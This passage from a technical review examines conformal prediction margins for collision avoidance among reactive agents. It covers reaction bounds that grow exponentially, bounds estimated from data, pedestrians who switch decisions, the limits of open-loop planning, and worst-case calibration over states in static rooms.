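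The margin calibrated from the recordings must also have fallen, because the formula would have given 1.36 m after five updates if it had stayed at 1.31 m. The other agents evidently became easier to predict as the ego quadcopter flew more directly. Rules that kept the initial 1.31 m could not reduce the margin in response and earned a lower reward.

None of the rules led to a collision, including those that ignored reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among robots that all avoided collisions in the same way, and responded to the ego quadcopter as if it did too, so a change in its policy hardly affected them. The margins were also large. Two quadcopters had to come within 11.5 cm of each other to collide, and the smallest reported margin was about nine times that distance. The study shows that the method can reduce an excessive margin,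 but it is a weak test of whether the allowance prevents collisions.

Its κ of 0.6 also lies outside the range in which the paper proves convergence. The margin settled anyway, which fits the smaller factor for shrinkage. The researchers also state that their rule reached a smaller final margin than recalibration without an allowance, which is harder to explain. If κ is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and both rules should approach it. The difference might be due to chance, since each calibration depended on the largest few of 200 errors. Otherwise, the reaction must have been stronger at some margins than κ = 0.6 allows.

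The program calibrated a margin for each of the five quadcopters and used the largest, intending to keep all five safe simultaneously. In general, if each margin holds with 90% probability, the union bound guarantees only that all five hold together with at least 50% probability. This flaw matters less here because, with 200 recordings and the stricter failure probability, each margin was the second largest error. On average, a new error exceeds such a margin about 1% of the time, so the chance that this happens for any of the five quadcopters is at most about 5%. Scoring each recording by the largest error among the five quadcopters would have given the intended guarantee directly.

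### The first margin

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the engineer knows a margin r_0 that is safe in the first episode. They suggest choosing one large enough to be safe for any plan the car is permitted to drive. The margin is 2 m in their running example and 8 m for the quadcopters. It must also be small enough to leave the car a workable plan, and a car that has to stay 8 m from every forecast position can't drive through most city streets.

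A mistake in r_0 endangers people in the first episode but does not invalidate the later guarantees. The program bases the second margin on the errors it records in the first episode, which are valid calibration data even if r_0 was too small, and then enlarges that margin using the expansion formula. Similarly, if residents change their habits, the program can correct its margin in the next episode, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm never returns to a more cautious threshold.

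Even with a safe first margin, the target of 90% permits 100 failures in an episode of 1,000 encounters. That target is suitable for a simulator, but for a car on a public road, α would have to be far smaller. The number of recordings would then rise steeply, because the correction for confidence has to be smaller than α. For α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the car would need about 1.5 million encounters per episode before the formula gave any finite margin.

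### The reaction bound over a longer drive

The paper derives β from constants that describe how the positions at one time step depend on those at the previous one:

β = (L_Yx · A + L_Yu) · Σ (L_Yy)^t, with A = L_Xu · Σ (L_Xx)^t

Both sums run from t = 0 to T − 1. A limits how far the car can end up from its old path. L_Yx and L_Yu limit how strongly the pedestrian responds to the car's position and input at each step. L_Yy describes how a difference in the pedestrian's position carries over to the next step. If L_Yy is above 1, differences grow exponentially.

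In the car study it is slightly above 1, because the repulsion spreads paths apart. Of two pedestrians who stand next to each other in front of the car, one gets pushed to the left and the other to the right. If the car always stays at least 0.8 m away, L_Yy is about 1.076. For a change of only 0.1 m/s in the car's plan, the formula then requires the following allowance:

| Length of the encounter | Added to the margin |
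|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.11 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 m |
| 5 seconds | 19 m |
| 10 seconds | 1,500 m |

The study's encounters last five seconds and the repulsion never exceeds 1 m/s, so the car can push the pedestrian at most 5 m. An allowance of 19 m is therefore far larger than any possible reaction. If the car could come arbitrarily close, there would be no finite bound, because the direction of the push reverses abruptly as the car passes through the pedestrian's position.

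Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that β grows exponentially with the length of the plan and can be overly conservative even for moderate lengths. With such a large β, the bound would still be valid, but the margin would hardly shrink. To keep one metre more distance within five seconds, the car must change its velocity by at least 0.2 m/s at some point, so κ in the car study would be at least 38. Each episode would then remove about 2.5% of the excess margin, so halving the excess would take 27 episodes, or 27,000 encounters. In the study, the margin was close to its final value after three updates, so the researchers must have used a much smaller κ than the formula gives.

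### Reaction bounds estimated from data

The paper suggests estimating the constants as a practical alternative. The engineer chooses several margins, computes the plan for each and records how people move. She then compares all pairs of margins and uses the largest observed ratio between the change in people's paths and the change that caused it.

The largest observed ratio cannot exceed the true maximum, and it is too small if people react most strongly between two tested margins. Earlier work shows that such an estimate is a valid upper bound with probability 1 − δ_β if the samples cover the range densely enough. The confidence in the safety guarantee then falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β, for example from 95% to 90% if δ and δ_β are both 5%.

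It is easy to measure how a pedestrian's reaction depends on the car's plan in a simulator, because the program can repeat an encounter with the same random numbers and a different plan. On a street, each pedestrian meets the car once, so the engineer sees their reaction to only one plan. The engineer can compare average reactions between groups, but the bound has to hold for everyone, and a difference between averages gives little information about the most sensitive person.

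The tested margins would also have to include small ones, since those are the margins the loop is meant to reach. The engineer would therefore need to drive close to people to find out whether doing so is safe. She could instead estimate β from only the margins she has already used and assume that people react no more strongly to the next one, but she would then not anticipate a sudden change in their behaviour.

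### People who change their minds

Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control*, divide the uncertainty about people into motion uncertainty, such as whether someone walks at 1.0 or 1.1 m/s, and decision uncertainty, which is about what the person will choose to do. The assumption of gradual reactions suits motion uncertainty, but decisions can change abruptly. If a slightly slower car makes a pedestrian cross instead of wait, after three seconds he is about 4 m from where he would have been. When the car's speed changes by only 1 cm/s, β would have to be at least 400 m per m/s to cover that difference, and no finite β is enough if an arbitrarily small change in speed can trigger the switch.

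Differences between people made such switches less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' region-specific margins, but these differences do not help Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, because β limits how far each individual can move.

A weaker condition would be enough to protect the margin. Suppose a change of plan makes at most 4% of people switch between waiting and crossing, and moves everyone else by at most 0.2 m. The engineer can then calibrate for 94% coverage instead of 90% and add 0.2 m to the margin. The extra four percentage points cover the people who switch, however far they move. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops conformal prediction for this combination of small shifts everywhere and large shifts in a few cases. Rahaman and colleagues use this method to correct their synthetic errors, but only for shifts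 with outside causes.

With such a condition, differences between people would help again. If the distances at which pedestrians stop yielding are spread evenly over 5 m, a plan that moves the car by 20 cm changes the decision of about 4% of them. The engineer would still need to know that spread and keep each change of plan small enough that fewer than 10% of people switch.

The car's plan can also jump when a slightly larger margin makes it pass a pedestrian on the other side. The paper derives L_U for convex planning problems with a unique best solution, but its own car study requires the car to stay outside a circle around each pedestrian, which is not a convex constraint. The implicit solver handles this better because it compares the actual plans. If a smaller margin would send the car to the other side, the solver computes a large difference between the plans and usually rejects that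 margin. The explicit solver sets the margin without checking the new plan, so it cannot detect the jump.

### A plan that does not respond during the encounter

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call their method an "episodic open-loop planner" and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first with valid guarantees in such interactive settings. Because the plan is open-loop, it includes no response to someone stepping in front of the car. The margin must also cover forecast errors over the entire encounter, whereas Lindemann and colleagues' closed-loop guarantee only needs to cover one-step errors.

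The planner can't simply add replanning. The bound uses the difference between two sequences of inputs, and that difference can be computed in advance only if the car doesn't react to what it observes. If the car responds to the pedestrian, a small change in his path changes the car's inputs, which changes his path again. This happens when a driver and a pedestrian each hesitate because the other does. Extending the proof would require bounding this whole exchange, and the bound would probably grow even faster over time.

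An emergency brake would make the car safer in practice, but it would also be part of the policy. People would respond to the braking, so the engineer would have to include it in her recordings and in the reaction bound.

The method also treats all encounters in an episode as repetitions of one situation, with a single forecast and plan. A car that approaches many different crossings would need a separate calibration for each type of crossing, or a plan that depends on the situation, which brings back the problem of feedback.

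### A margin for every position in a room

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2024) seek a guarantee that holds whatever states the planner visits. Their robot moves through buildings and uses a pre-trained neural network to predict which parts of a room are occupied. The room does not react to the robot, but the policy still affects the network's errors because it determines where the robot looks from. For example, the network may recognise a chair less reliably from behind a table than from the door.

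They therefore treat each environment as a single sample and use the worst error over all states as its score:

S = max over all states x of error(x, room)

If calibration gives a margin q for these scores, then with the chosen probability the network's error in a new room is at most q from every position. The engineer can replace the planner without recalibrating. The method requires exchangeability only between rooms and needs no reaction bound. However, the margin is larger, because one bad viewpoint determines the score even if the robot would never go there.

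Mei and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot in indoor environments, with objects that were not in the training or calibration data. The experiments supported the guarantee, and the method kept the robot safe significantly more often than the methods they compared it with.

The approach requires obstacles that stay where they are. In a static room, an engineer can measure the network's error from one camera position after another. For a pedestrian, the corresponding score would be the largest forecast error over all plans the car might drive, but he walks past only once, so the engineer can observe the error for only one plan. A simulator could repeat the same pedestrian for many plans and calibrate on the largest error, but the resulting margin would be valid for real people only if they reacted like the simulated ones. For their first episode, Mirzaeedodangeh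 and colleagues also need a margin that covers all the plans. With such a margin, the car could safely drive any plan that kept it, and the later episodes would be needed only to make the car less cautious.
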